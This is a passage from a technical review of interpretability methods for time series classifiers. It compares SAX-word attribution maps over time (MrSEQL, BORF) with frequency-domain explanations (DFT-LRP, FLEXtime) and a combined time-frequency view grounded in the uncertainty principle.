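| From "aa" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Map | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The word "aba" also occurs in the windows of six, but it receives nothing there because it is a different feature at that setting. The peak at time-stamp 7 is paler than the peak at time-stamp 3. The later peak shares a segment with the 0 before it, and their average, 2.5, is below that window's mean of 2.83, so the piece "aa" represents the peak as part of a low stretch.

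The map adds up to 1.0, while the two coefficients add up to 0.4, because every time-stamp in a match receives the match's full share. A long match therefore puts more colour on the series than a short one with the same coefficient. The map shows which stretches matched and in which direction they pushed the score, but adding up the colours does not give the score.

### What the maps showed on GunPoint and Coffee

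SAX-VSM misclassified one of the 150 GunPoint test series. Its highest-weighted pattern for the Gun class covers the upward arm movement, where the actor makes small extra movements to lift and aim the gun. For the Point class, the highest-weighted pattern is the dip near the end. The second-highest is near the start, where the hand rises without first reaching down for a gun. A missing movement can therefore show up on the map if its absence leaves a smoother curve that has its own word.

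The MrSEQL maps highlight the same bump and dip. Le Nguyen and colleagues list the ten features with the largest coefficients, which all lie between 0.054 and 0.066 in size, so no single feature dominates. Several of these features describe long movements. For example, "bbbcddddd" in windows of 53 describes a fall from just above the window's mean to its lowest quarter, over about 30 of the 150 time-stamps. The maps highlight the regions where many such stretches overlap.

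Coffee is a UCR data set in which each series is the infrared spectrum of a coffee sample, either Arabica or Robusta. The 286 positions in each series are wavenumbers from 800 to 1,900 per centimetre, not times. SAX-VSM gave its highest weight to a pattern in the chlorogenic acid region, followed by one in the caffeine region. MrSEQL also highlighted both regions. Senin and Malinchik report that these two compounds cause the difference in flavour between the two coffees, and that the chemists who recorded the spectra had already identified the same regions with another statistical method.

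The Coffee dataset supports mapping back better than GunPoint does, because the chemical analysis does not depend on SAX or on anyone's impression of the curves. This evidence is still more about the data than about the classifier. Both methods also average segments of a spectrum and convert the averages into words, so agreement between them could come from that shared step.

Each series in OSULeaf traces the outline of a leaf, so Senin and Malinchik could mark the highest-weighted patterns on the leaf photographs as well as on the curves. The patterns fell on the lobes, tips and serrated edges that botanists use to tell the species apart, though SAX-VSM still misclassified 10.7% of the test leaves.

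### The jump study

Le Nguyen and colleagues tested MrSEQL's maps on a problem of their own, the countermovement jump, which coaches use to measure leg power. The athlete stands with hands on hips, squats until the knees reach 90 degrees, and immediately jumps as high as possible. The test fails if the athlete bends the legs in the air or stumbles on landing.

Ten people each wore a sensor on the dominant foot that recorded acceleration 1,024 times a second. Each made 20 acceptable jumps, 20 with bent legs and 20 with a stumble. The Bluetooth connection failed twice, which left 598 recordings in three classes. Le Nguyen and colleagues combined the three directions of acceleration into one magnitude, trained the classifiers on 70% of the participants and tested them on the rest.

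They prepared the data in three ways and reported error rates. The support vector machine and the random forest, two general-purpose classifiers, used summary statistics such as the mean and the number of peaks.

| Preparation | MrSEQL, SAX words only | WEASEL | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recordings | 0.123 | out of memory | 0.195 | 0.251 |
| Cropped to the jump | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
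| Cropped and resampled to 500 values | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.084 | 0.039 |

MrSEQL had the lowest error on the full recordings, which ran from 1,231 to 6,710 values, and came second to WEASEL after cropping. The test set had about 179 recordings, so MrSEQL's error rates correspond to 22, 10 and 5 mistakes. In the last row, WEASEL made two fewer mistakes than MrSEQL. All the test jumps came from three people, and testing on three others might have changed the ranking.

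An expert in the biomechanics of jumping then judged how well each method's decisions could be explained. For WEASEL, BOSS and the methods based on summary statistics, the reasons for right and wrong decisions remained largely unknown. MrSEQL's maps highlighted the stumble after landing and the part of the flight in which the athlete bent the legs. The expert found these maps most useful next to the map of a normal jump, and thought they could help athletes learn which part of a movement to correct. In the stumble class, the map also unexpectedly marked the first spike of the landing, which suggested that the acceleration already differs just after the foot touches the ground.

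One expert's approval is evidence that a specialist can read these maps and connect them with something an athlete could change. This matters because an unreadable map is useless even if it is faithful. But the expert knew where a stumble happens, and would presumably have approved any map that coloured the landing, including one drawn from the difference between the class averages without a classifier. Le Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing decoy maps, consulting a second expert or separately examining the jumps that MrSEQL got wrong.

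The unexpected landing spike is more interesting because prior belief cannot explain it. It supports two testable claims. A biomechanist could measure whether landings before a stumble differ at first contact. To test whether MrSEQL used that difference, someone could alter the spike and run the classifier again. Other researchers later applied this kind of test to MrSEQL's maps.

The displayed jumps had also been cropped and resampled, which adds another step to the mapping. If a cropped jump contained 2,000 values, each of the 500 positions on the map stands for four of them, or about four thousandths of a second. In a longer jump, each position stands for more time.

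### BORF: spreading SHAP values over the series

*Fast, Interpretable, and Deterministic Time Series Classification With a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) presents the most explicit version of the mapping. Its method, BORF, counts SAX words from dilated windows, and a match highlights only the values that the window samples. For example, a window that samples nine values, one at every second time-stamp, highlights nine of the 17 time-stamps it spans, though matches in neighbouring windows can highlight the ones it skips.

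Two of BORF's design choices improve its maps. It treats a window as flat if the window's standard deviation is at most 15% of the whole series' standard deviation, so small fluctuations in a flat stretch do not produce the same word as a real movement. It also makes no random choices, so training it again on the same data gives the same map. MrSQM and the methods based on random filters do not guarantee this. A map that changed with every run would be hard to act on, though repeatability does not prove that a map is faithful.

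The classifier is a Ridge classifier on the counts, after a function that grows roughly like a logarithm has compressed them. Spinnato and colleagues use SHAP to give each word k a value φₖ, which measures how far its count pushed the prediction towards or away from a class. They then compute the map in two steps. Their notation handles several channels at once, with one row for each channel and one column for each time-stamp. For a single channel, time-stamp i receives

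ψᵢ = Σₖ φₖ · [i ∈ Tₖ]

where Tₖ is the set of time-stamps covered by matches of word k, and the bracket is 1 if i is in the set and 0 if not. Because Tₖ is a set, a time-stamp that lies under ten overlapping matches of the same word still receives φₖ only once.

This sum has the same problem as the MrSEQL map, since every covered time-stamp receives the full value. Spinnato and colleagues therefore multiply the whole map by one factor:

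ψ*ᵢ = ψᵢ · (Σₖ φₖ over the words that occur) / (Σᵢ ψᵢ)

The rescaled map adds up to the total SHAP value of the words that occur in the series.

The eight-value series from the MrSEQL example can illustrate this rescaling. BORF uses whole words, so this example assigns a SHAP value of 0.6 to "aba" in windows of three and −0.2 to "baa" in windows of six. The matches of "aba" cover time-stamps 2 to 4 and 6 to 8, and the match of "baa" covers 2 to 7. Before rescaling, time-stamp 1 has a value of 0, time-stamp 5 has −0.2, time-stamp 8 has 0.6, and time-stamps 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 have 0.4 each. These values add up to 2.4 and the SHAP values add up to 0.4, so the scaling factor is 0.4/2.4, or one sixth. After rescaling, time-stamp 1 still has 0, time-stamp 5 has about −0.033, time-stamp 8 has 0.1, and the other five have about 0.067 each, so the map sums to 0.4.

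A single factor works in the example because each word covers six time-stamps. It cannot restore the balance between words that cover different numbers of time-stamps, and it becomes unstable when positive and negative values nearly cancel.

Some of the SHAP total belongs to words that do not occur in the series, so they have no time-stamps to colour. Spinnato and colleagues show the most important of these words in a second plot beside the map. It shows, in grey, the stretches of other series that produced the word, with the most typical stretch in the colour of the word's SHAP value. The reader can then see the missing shape without it being given a false location in the series.

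Their example is a cylinder from the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel dataset. The map is strongest from about time-stamp 30 to 90, where the cylinder is, and fades at both ends, which are mostly noise. The second plot shows the word "0,1,1,2", in which each digit is a letter and higher digits stand for higher values. The word describes a gradual climb, typical of a bell, and its absence was strong evidence for the cylinder. A map alone would have left out this evidence. Marking the absence somewhere on the cylinder would also have been wrong, because the climb is missing from the whole series.

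A companion plot for the whole data set shows how often each series contains a word and what SHAP value that count received. Bells usually contain "0,1,1,2" more than ten times, which pushes the prediction towards Bell. Most bells also contain "0,2", a steeper rise, more than ten times, but a count of about ten pushes the prediction towards Funnel. Spinnato and colleagues conclude that the model recognised this count as atypical for bells and cylinders. The SHAP formula for a linear model suggests a simpler explanation, since it gives a count below the average the opposite sign from a count above it. In either case, the colour of a matched stretch depends partly on how often the word occurs elsewhere in the series.

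The maps are less helpful on FingerMovements, where 28 electrodes record brain activity just before a person presses a key with the left or right hand. For one left-hand example, the colour was spread over the recordings, with no moment standing out. The map still showed which electrodes mattered most, and for half of the 12 displayed channels the most important missing word was the same falling shape, "2,0". BORF's accuracy on this two-class problem was 0.56, little better than guessing, so the diffuse map may accurately reflect a classifier that had learned few useful patterns. Spinnato and colleagues then added up the word counts of the two electrodes at the back of the head separately from those of the other 26. Accuracy rose to 0.61, which suggests that the explanations can help improve a classifier even when they do not single out a moment.

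These readable features lower accuracy somewhat. Across 158 data sets, BORF's median accuracy was 0.86, about two percentage points below that of the combination of MultiRocket and Hydra. BORF was more accurate than MrSEQL on 104 of the data sets and less accurate on 45. Guillaume's FERRETS, another word-based method, was significantly more accurate than BORF on the UCR archive in 2026.

### Uneven sampling and other classifiers

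Mapping back is more useful, but needs more care, when measurements arrive at irregular times. For example, a hospital might record a patient's pulse every minute during an emergency and every few hours afterwards. *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* (Spinnato, 2026) adapts BORF to such data by weighting each value by the time since the previous one. Suppose a sensor reads 10 three times, one second apart, and then reads 2 after a gap of seven seconds. The plain average is 8, while the weighted average is (3 × 10 + 7 × 2)/10 = 4.4. The rest of the method, including the map and the separate plot of missing words, stays the same.

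The demonstration uses a data set of three kinds of curve, called alembics, bowls and flasks, that differ in how the time axis is skewed. The map of an alembic is strongest where the curve falls quickly in the first half, and the map of a flask is strongest where the curve rises after a late valley. The weighting clearly matters on this data set, where the new method scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, compared with 0.33 for BORF with the same linear classifier. The two tied on 6 of the 15 data sets. Spinnato leaves measuring the explanations' quality and stability to future work, so two years after BORF, the evidence for its maps still consists mainly of examples that look right.

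*MASCOTS* (2025) uses the same words to explain classifiers that do not work with words. It trains a stand-in model on BORF's word counts to approximate a classifier whose workings are hidden. An attribution method finds the words that influence the stand-in's predictions, and MASCOTS then changes those words in the series to produce a counterfactual, an altered series that receives a different label. Each word can still be traced to its windows, but the weights come from the stand-in, so they explain the hidden classifier only to the extent that both models rely on the same patterns.

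### Why the maps leave out Fourier words

All the maps above come from SAX words. Le Nguyen and colleagues left out SFA words because they knew of no good way to display them. Similarly, Spinnato and colleagues, in their comparison of classifiers, count the features of MrSEQL and MrSQM as interpretable only without SFA, which they say loses information about time.

The restriction barely affected accuracy in the jump study, where the SAX, SFA and combined versions of MrSEQL had comparable error rates. However, it is not quite clear which classifier the maps describe. According to the text, it is the SAX version, but according to the caption under the maps, it is the combined one. If the caption is right, the maps show only part of what that classifier used, and the expert could not see how large the missing part was.

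An SFA word's window is known just as well as a SAX word's, and the formula at the start of this section assigns it an exact share of the score. But SFA letters describe waves that fill the window, so they cannot narrow the location to part of it as SAX letters do. MrSEQL's windows can be nearly as long as the series, and colouring one that long would colour almost the whole series.

The colour would also not show what the letters mean. FERRETS chooses each of its word sources with equal probability, so about half of its words are Fourier words. A user can decode every letter in them. One letter might record that the real part of the second Fourier coefficient was above its median in the training data. A highlighted stretch shows where that was true, but not which wave was involved.

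## Second view: frequency features should be shown as frequencies

Some researchers plot attributions for Fourier features along a frequency axis, which avoids the problem of displaying them over time. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) give the simplest argument for this in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*. If a model classifies a single sine wave by its frequency, no peak or trough matters more than another, because they all carry the same information. Colouring only some of them would wrongly suggest that the evidence is concentrated there.

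Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built such a classifier by hand to know exactly how it works. Waves in one class repeat about once a second (1 Hz), and those in the other about four times a second (4 Hz). One filter lets through only waves slower than 2.5 Hz, and another only faster ones. The classifier then replaces the negative values in each filter's output with zero and averages the result. For a wave of amplitude a and a filter that multiplies waves of that frequency by b, this average is ab/π.

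The map over time, computed with integrated gradients, highlights points at regular intervals along the wave, and a reader could not tell from it what the classifier does. The map over frequencies puts all the attribution on 1 Hz for a slow wave and on 4 Hz for a fast one. The attribution equals ab/π, so repeating this with waves of many frequencies shows what each filter lets through. Few explanations can be checked against a known mechanism in this way. However, the example suits the frequency domain. A single spike contains all frequencies in equal strength, so a classifier that detected spikes would have a simple map over time and a flat one over frequencies.

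### The virtual inspection layer

Many neural networks for time series take raw values, so they have no frequency inputs that could receive attributions. Vielhaben and colleagues add such inputs without retraining the network:

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

Here T converts the series to frequencies and T⁻¹ converts it back. The two cancel out, so every prediction stays the same. A researcher can treat the frequencies T(x) as the input and T⁻¹ as the network's first layer, then use an attribution method to find how much each frequency contributed to a prediction. Vielhaben and colleagues call the extra layer a virtual inspection layer. The method works with any invertible linear transformation.

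The main method, DFT-LRP, combines the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). After LRP assigns relevance to the time-stamps, one more step maps that relevance to frequencies. SAX words are handled in the opposite direction, with relevance mapped from the words to the time-stamps.

### The DFT-LRP formula

Number the time-stamps from 0 to N − 1 and divide the Fourier coefficients by N, as in the formula for SFA. Coefficient k then has a strength r_k and a phase φ_k, which records where in its cycle the wave starts. The inverse transform adds the waves up to recover the series:

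x_n = Σₖ r_k cos(2πkn/N + φ_k)

Each term in this sum is the contribution of wave k to the value at time-stamp n. LRP's basic rule divides the time-stamp's relevance, R_n, among the waves in proportion to these contributions. Wave k therefore receives the fraction r_k cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) / x_n of R_n. Adding up its shares over all time-stamps gives its relevance:

R_k = r_k Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) · R_n / x_n

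To check conservation, add this up over all the waves and change the order of the sums:

Σₖ R_k = Σₙ (R_n / x_n) · Σₖ r_k cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) = Σₙ (R_n / x_n) · x_n = Σₙ R_n

At each time-stamp, the contributions add up to x_n, which cancels the denominator, so the total relevance is the same in both domains. Vielhaben and colleagues subtract the phase and omit a factor of 1/√N that their version of the transform needs, so the formula as printed does not conserve relevance. Kechris and colleagues, who derive the formula from integrated gradients, add the phase. In practice, the denominator also includes a small constant to avoid division by zero, so conservation is only approximate.

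The series 3, 1, −1, 1 is the sum of a mean of 1 and a wave 2, 0, −2, 0, which completes one cycle. If a classifier's score is the first value minus the third, the score is 4 and the relevances of the time-stamps are 3, 0, 1 and 0. The first time-stamp gets three times as much relevance as the third, even though the wave moves both values equally far from the mean and the mean cancels out of the score.

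DFT-LRP removes this distortion. The ratios R_n / x_n are 1, 0, −1 and 0. For the mean (k = 0), the cosine is 1 everywhere, so the ratios sum to 0 and the mean receives no relevance. For the wave (k = 1), the cosines are also 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the ratios weighted by these cosines sum to 2. In the transform of a real series, such a wave appears twice, at k and N − k, each time with half the amplitude. Each copy has a strength of 1 and receives a relevance of 2, so the wave receives the whole score of 4.

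The formula multiplies by r_k, so a frequency that is absent from the series gets no relevance, even if its absence decided the class. BORF's maps also leave out words that are absent from the series, so Spinnato and colleagues show those in a second plot.

### The short-time version

DFT-LRP treats the series as a whole and gives no indication of when a frequency occurred. For speech and other signals that change over time, Vielhaben and colleagues also use the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the series into windows and transforms each one separately. Relevance then goes to pairs of a window m and a frequency k:

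R_{m,k} = r_{m,k} Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φ_{m,k}) · R_n / (W_n x_n)

The sum runs over the time-stamps in window m, and N is now the length of the transform. Windows may overlap and may give less weight to values near their edges, so W_n, the total weight of all windows at time-stamp n, prevents double counting.

The total relevance stays the same for any choice of windows. A user may also want the relevance in each window to match that of the time-stamps it covers. This requires windows that do not overlap. In practice, these windows must have sharp edges, because windows that fade out would lose the values between them. But sharp edges add frequencies that were not in the signal, which makes the map harder to read.

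### Tests on synthetic waves

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on series of 2,560 values, each a sum of sine waves with added noise. A small neural network had to detect which of four frequencies were present: 5, 16, 32 or 53 cycles per series. It labelled 99.9% of the test series correctly with little noise and 99.7% with strong noise, so it almost certainly used those four frequencies. Each score below is the share of all positive relevance that fell on these frequencies.

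| Transform | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Windows of 1,280 values | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Windows of 640 values | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Windows of 256 values | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Ignoring frequencies above 60 cycles, which contained only noise, eliminated the loss from strong noise. DFT-LRP had given a little relevance to each of many noise frequencies. The short-time scores fall because a short window cannot separate similar frequencies. These waves ran unchanged through the whole series, so dividing it into windows could only lose information. A sound that starts and stops would be a fairer test of the short-time version.

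Integrated gradients and gradient times input scored the same as LRP when combined with the same inspection layer. The network was nearly linear, and the three methods give the same results on linear models, so this result supports the inspection layer more than LRP in particular. The gradient alone scored only 0.51 with little noise.

### Tests on voices

Vielhaben and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to recognise a speaker's sex in AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 speakers. The network trained on the waveform was 92% accurate, and the one trained on the strengths of the frequencies was 98% accurate. DFT-LRP made it possible to compare the two networks in the frequency domain. They could not be compared on a map over time because the second network never receives the time-stamps.

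The correlation between the two networks' relevances averaged only 0.43. For men, the waveform network relied most on 99 to 156 Hz, 276 to 307 Hz and 425 to 438 Hz. The first band matches the usual pitch of a male voice, 85 to 155 Hz, and the others are near multiples of it. The frequency network relied mostly on the pitch itself, from 83 to 160 Hz. For women, the frequency network also gave high relevance to 18 to 20 Hz, which is noise. The more accurate network therefore used at least one questionable feature, which its accuracy alone would not reveal.

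They also planted a flaw in a digit classifier by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the recordings of "zero" and to no other digit. The resulting network was about 94% accurate, like one trained on clean recordings, but when noise was added to recordings of any digit, it labelled 98% of them as "zero". In the frequency domain, its relevance scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was, while the network trained on clean recordings relied on the speaker's pitch and its multiples.

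Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that only the frequency domain can reveal such a strategy. This is slightly too strong, because their map over time, unlike the clean network's, showed relevance at the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking. An attentive reader would have suspected a problem but could not have identified low-frequency noise as the cause.

Another test on the digit classifier gives the frequency view less support. Vielhaben and colleagues started from an empty signal, added features in order of LRP relevance, and measured how quickly the classifier recovered the right digit. The average score was 0.73 for time-stamps, 0.69 for the short-time version and 0.66 for frequencies. The frequency maps were the least complex, with an entropy of 6.00 compared with 6.69 for time, but the classifier did not recover the digit any faster with frequency features.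 The researchers caution that the scores are hard to compare because partial signals contain different artefacts in each domain.

### The mean of a heartbeat

The last experiment used a network that sorts single heartbeats into five categories with 95.3% accuracy. For one normal beat, the relevance map over time highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope. DFT-LRP instead gave a large part of the relevance to k = 0, the mean of the whole series. Across the test set, the mean had the highest relevance of any frequency in 44.3% of the beats, and the share was higher for normal beats. The text calls 44.3% a majority, but it is less than half. The figure counts only the mean, not other low frequencies.

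Vielhaben and colleagues infer that the network had learned a shortcut that no cardiologist would use, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, LRP compares each frequency with zero, so a mean that was large but identical in every beat could receive high relevance without helping to separate the classes. SHAP would give that mean no relevance, because it compares each feature with its average over the data. Second, the mean could carry medical information. The beats were padded to 1.5 seconds, and if the padding consisted of zeros, a shorter beat would have had a lower mean, other things being equal. Shifting the mean of each beat and running the network again would show how much the mean affected its output, but Vielhaben and colleagues report no such test.

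### Explanation spaces

Rezaei and Liu turned the same idea into a general wrapper in 2024. For a classifier M and any transformation F with an inverse, they define a new classifier:

M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)), with z = F(x)

M′ takes frequencies, or whatever F produces, and gives the same predictions as M. Any attribution method can then explain M′ as if it were an ordinary model. Rezaei and Liu describe the inspection layer as limited to LRP, but Vielhaben and colleagues had already combined it with three other methods. The newer contribution is the choice of domains, which they call explanation spaces. Besides frequency and time-frequency, they propose three:

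- The difference space replaces each value with its change from the previous one, so a hand at rest becomes a row of zeros.
- The min-zero space shifts the series so that its lowest value is zero. This suits power consumption, where zero should mean that an appliance is off.
- The decomposition space splits the series into components such as a trend and a repeating cycle.

To choose among them, Rezaei and Liu favour the sparsest explanation, meaning the one that concentrates on the fewest features. After rescaling the attributions E₁ to Eₙ to lie between 0 and 1, they measure sparsity as

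(Σᵢ (1 − Eᵢ) / (n − 1))^β, with β > 1

The measure is 1 for a single non-zero attribution and 0 for a uniform map. It replaces entropy, the usual measure, because entropy has no fixed upper limit and grows with the number of small attributions. In one example from ElectricDevices, entropy slightly favoured the frequency domain, although the map over time had far fewer prominent features. The replacement measure gave 0.80 for time and 0.40 for frequency.

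They tested nine attribution methods on two neural networks. The table shows some of the results for integrated gradients on one of the networks, a ResNet. The percentage is the share of series whose label changed after they zeroed every feature whose attribution was more than negligible. The second number is the sparsity, which they leave out when fewer than half of the labels changed.

| Data set | Time | Frequency | Difference |
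|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 51%, 0.58 | 98%, 0.90 | 51%, 0.43 |
| GunPoint | 50%, 0.48 | 64%, 0.88 | 70%, 0.69 |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 5% | 54%, 0.76 | 100%, 0.80 |
| ElectricDevices | 100%, 0.67 | 98%, 0.54 | 99%, 0.64 |

On FordA, frequencies give both the sparsest and the most faithful explanation, which strongly supports showing them. The ElectricDevices results do not support showing frequencies, which fits Le Nguyen and colleagues' finding that SAX words work better than SFA words on device data.

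Rezaei and Liu expected the difference space to suit the hand movements in GunPoint, but frequency gave the sparsest maps. Their explanation is that GunPoint contains only low frequencies, so only the first few components can receive much attribution. This suggests a weakness in choosing a space by sparsity. A smooth arm movement has few strong frequencies whatever the classifier has learned, and knowing that the lowest ones matter does not tell a reader about the bump or the dip. The sparsity rule would also reject the difference space, even though it changed more labels than frequency did (70% compared with 64%).

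The wrapper could in principle explain classifiers that count words, though Rezaei and Liu tested it only on neural networks. Gradient-based methods would fail because a count changes only when a value crosses a breakpoint between letters. Occlusion needs only the predictions, so a user could remove one frequency from a series and see how WEASEL 2.0's prediction changes. The result would still describe the classifier's features indirectly, because SFA words are built from the frequencies of a window, not those of the whole series.

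### Masking frequencies

Other methods find important frequencies by removing them. *FreqRISE* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) hides random sets of frequencies many times and scores each frequency by how well the classifier does when that frequency is present. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, but it needs many of them.

Much the same group then replaced the random masks with a learned one in *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024). The method uses a bank of filters to split the series into frequency bands and gives each band a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights so that the weighted sum of the bands still leads to the same prediction, while a penalty keeps the average weight small. The bands that keep a high weight form the explanation.

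They use bands because removing single Fourier components distorts the signal. In a recording of a man saying "one", they kept only 124 to 130 Hz by setting all other components to zero. The first 2,800 of the 8,000 values then contained oscillations that a proper filter did not produce. A classifier could react to such artefacts instead of the missing frequencies.

To compare methods, they kept the 10% of frequencies that each ranked highest and measured the probability the classifier gave to the true class. For spoken digits, this was 0.91 with FLEXtime, 0.86 with FreqRISE and 0.60 with integrated gradients on a virtual inspection layer. The differences mean less on heartbeats, where FLEXtime scored 0.87 and a random 10% of the frequencies scored 0.81.

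### Integrated gradients in any domain

Kechris and colleagues generalise integrated gradients to frequencies and many other domains. Their path from the baseline, here all zeros, to the series runs through the coefficients of the chosen domain. At each step, the method converts the coefficients back to a series, runs the model on it and records the slope of the output with respect to every coefficient.

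A Fourier coefficient has a real part p and an imaginary part q, so its attribution has two terms:

IG_k = (p_k − p′_k) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂p_k dα + (q_k − q′_k) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂q_k dα

Here p′ and q′ belong to the baseline, and α runs along the path from the baseline to the series. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), as in the original method. For the Fourier transform, the result is equivalent to integrated gradients with a virtual inspection layer. The advantage of this procedure is that it works for any invertible, differentiable transformation, including complex ones.

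The main example is a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. The network predicts a number rather than a class, but the example shows when frequencies are useful. A clean recording contains a wave at the heart's frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency, while arm movements add other frequencies. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the attributions fell on the two heart frequencies, but in another, where it was off by 26.78 beats, they fell on frequencies that did not come from the heart. A map over time could not show this difference, because every value in the recording mixes the heartbeat with the movement.

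They tested the attributions by deleting the highest-ranked 3% of features from the recordings of 15 people. Deleting frequencies changed the estimate by 66.39 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.13 for time-stamps. This comparison favours frequencies, because removing one alters the whole recording, while removing a time-stamp alters a single value. Deleting randomly chosen frequencies, which is a better comparison, changed the estimate by only 8.53 beats per minute, so the highest-ranked frequencies were clearly ones the network used.

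For a seizure classifier, they instead separated the signals from many electrodes into independent sources, such as epileptic activity and muscle movement. Deleting the highest-ranked source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.178, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

The best domain can depend on the question as well as the data. When Kechris and colleagues ran tests on AudioMNIST, time-frequency maps were the most faithful when the task was to recognise the speaker's sex, but maps based on the cepstrum, a transform of the logarithm of the spectrum, were narrowly ahead when the task was to recognise digits. They warn that a poorly chosen domain still produces clean-looking maps, which can mislead. The user therefore has to know something about the signal before asking for an explanation.

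### Wavelets, brain rhythms and available software

A wavelet is a short wave that covers a limited stretch of the series, so its attribution has both a rough frequency and a rough position. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients for sound, images and three-dimensional volumes. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) explains time series classifiers at several wavelet resolutions and uses the results at one resolution to refine those at another.

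Moving explanations out of the time domain does not always make them more faithful. In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) altered parts of the short-time spectrum and measured the effect on the classifier. Averaged over nine UCR data sets, LIME's faithfulness score rose from 0.139 in the time domain to 0.146 in the time-frequency domain, while SHAP's fell from 0.131 to 0.128. These differences are much smaller than the variation between classifiers.

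Frequency explanations suit brain recordings because neurologists already divide these signals into named bands, such as alpha waves from 8 to 13 Hz. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) removes one band from one electrode's signal and uses the result as the baseline for integrated gradients. The attributions then add up to the effect of restoring that band on the model's output, which is easier to interpret than a comparison with a flat line.

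However, a high score for a band does not prove that the model uses a rhythm in that band. The spectrum of a brain recording has a smooth overall shape, with more power at low frequencies than at high ones, and this shape does not come from any rhythm. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) shows that neural networks rely on this shape in some tasks, and recommends ruling out this reliance before claiming that a model uses alpha or any other band. The same problem appeared in heartbeat recordings.

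Standard tools include few of these methods. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), a review from August, found only one method, DFT-LRP, that explains a time series in the frequency and time-frequency domains. Kechris and colleagues have released their own library.

### The reply: when did it happen?

The main objection is that many users need to know when something happened. In the jump study, the expert valued MrSEQL's maps because they showed an athlete which part of the movement to correct. A list of frequencies would not distinguish legs that bent in the air from a stumble after landing. A doctor checking a suspicious heartbeat also has to find it in the recording first.

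Brüsch and colleagues applied FLEXtime to a classifier of sleep stages and averaged the explanations for each stage. The average for N2, a stage of light sleep, had peaks near 3 and 13 Hz. The 13 Hz peak matches sleep spindles, bursts of 12 to 14 Hz that specialists use to recognise N2. But specialists also look for K-complexes, which are single events at particular moments, and FLEXtime gives no information about time. A specialist could not use its output to find K-complexes or spindles in the recording, or to check whether the classifier had mistaken something else for a spindle.

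Matching peaks to known rhythms can also be too easy. REM sleep had peaks at 5 and 24 Hz, which Brüsch and colleagues linked to wide bands from the literature, 2 to 6 Hz and 16 to 32 Hz. The expected alpha waves were missing for the waking state, which they attribute to the electrode's position. These explanations are reasonable, but a specialist could test them if shown the corresponding stretches of the recording.

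Research on time-based explanations has therefore continued. *CoLaX* (2026), from November, still defines an explanation as one importance score per time-stamp, though it also reports the wider context in which a local pattern matters. *MIX* ends by converting its chosen features to whichever view the user prefers, including the original series.

Supporters of frequency maps can answer that some features don't belong to a particular moment. A speaker's pitch, an engine's hum and background noise last throughout a recording, so highlighting one stretch of it would mislead. Users also don't necessarily like maps over time. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred similar training examples to a series overlaid with relevance scores.

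The short-time version is a compromise. With windows a tenth as long as the series, a doctor could see roughly when something happened, but on the synthetic waves only 0.36 of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies at that window length. Rezaei and colleagues later argued that users should see both the time and frequency domains, because the uncertainty principle limits how concentrated a signal can be in both at once.

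## Third view: explanations in both time and frequency are needed

A classifier can use a short shape and a steady rhythm in the same series. MrSEQL is designed to do this by combining SAX and SFA words, although its maps show only the SAX words. A neural network trained on raw values may also learn both. Rezaei and colleagues argue that in such cases a map in one domain shows only one of the two features, so users should see one map over time and another over frequencies.

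Suppose a shape covering 20 of 1,000 time-stamps and a rhythm running through the whole series contribute equally to the score, each with a total attribution of 1. The shape adds 0.05 to each time-stamp it covers, while the rhythm adds about 0.001 to every time-stamp. The rhythm's colour is therefore fifty times paler, and a reader would probably miss it. When attribution is shown over frequencies instead, the rhythm appears as a sharp peak, and the shape is faint because its attribution is spread over many frequencies.

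Most researchers show the map in the domain in which the model was trained. Rezaei and Liu had earlier recommended showing it in whichever domain makes it sparsest. Under either rule, the user sees only one map.

### A limit on how concentrated a signal can be

Rezaei and colleagues wanted a way to detect when the two maps show different features. They use the uncertainty principle, which Werner Heisenberg introduced in 1927 for the position and momentum of a particle. David Donoho and Philip Stark published a version for finite sequences in 1989. For a sequence of N values and its Fourier transform,

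N_t · N_f ≥ N

Here N_t is the number of non-zero values in the sequence and N_f is the number in its transform. A single spike has N_t = 1 and N_f = N, while a constant series has N_t = N and N_f = 1. A sequence of 16 values with a spike at every fourth position has four non-zero values, and so does its transform. In all three cases the product of N_t and N_f is N, the smallest possible for a non-zero sequence.

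This version is useless for attributions, because most methods give every time-stamp at least a tiny non-zero value. The test therefore uses Donoho and Stark's tolerant form:

N_t · N_f ≥ N(1 − (ε_t + ε_f))²

To apply it, we scale the sequence and its transform so that the squares in each add up to 1. N_t is now the size of a chosen set of time-stamps, and ε_t is the square root of the sum of the squares outside that set. N_f and ε_f are defined the same way for frequencies. A tolerance of 0.3 means the squares of the entries left out add up to at most 0.3² = 9% of the total.

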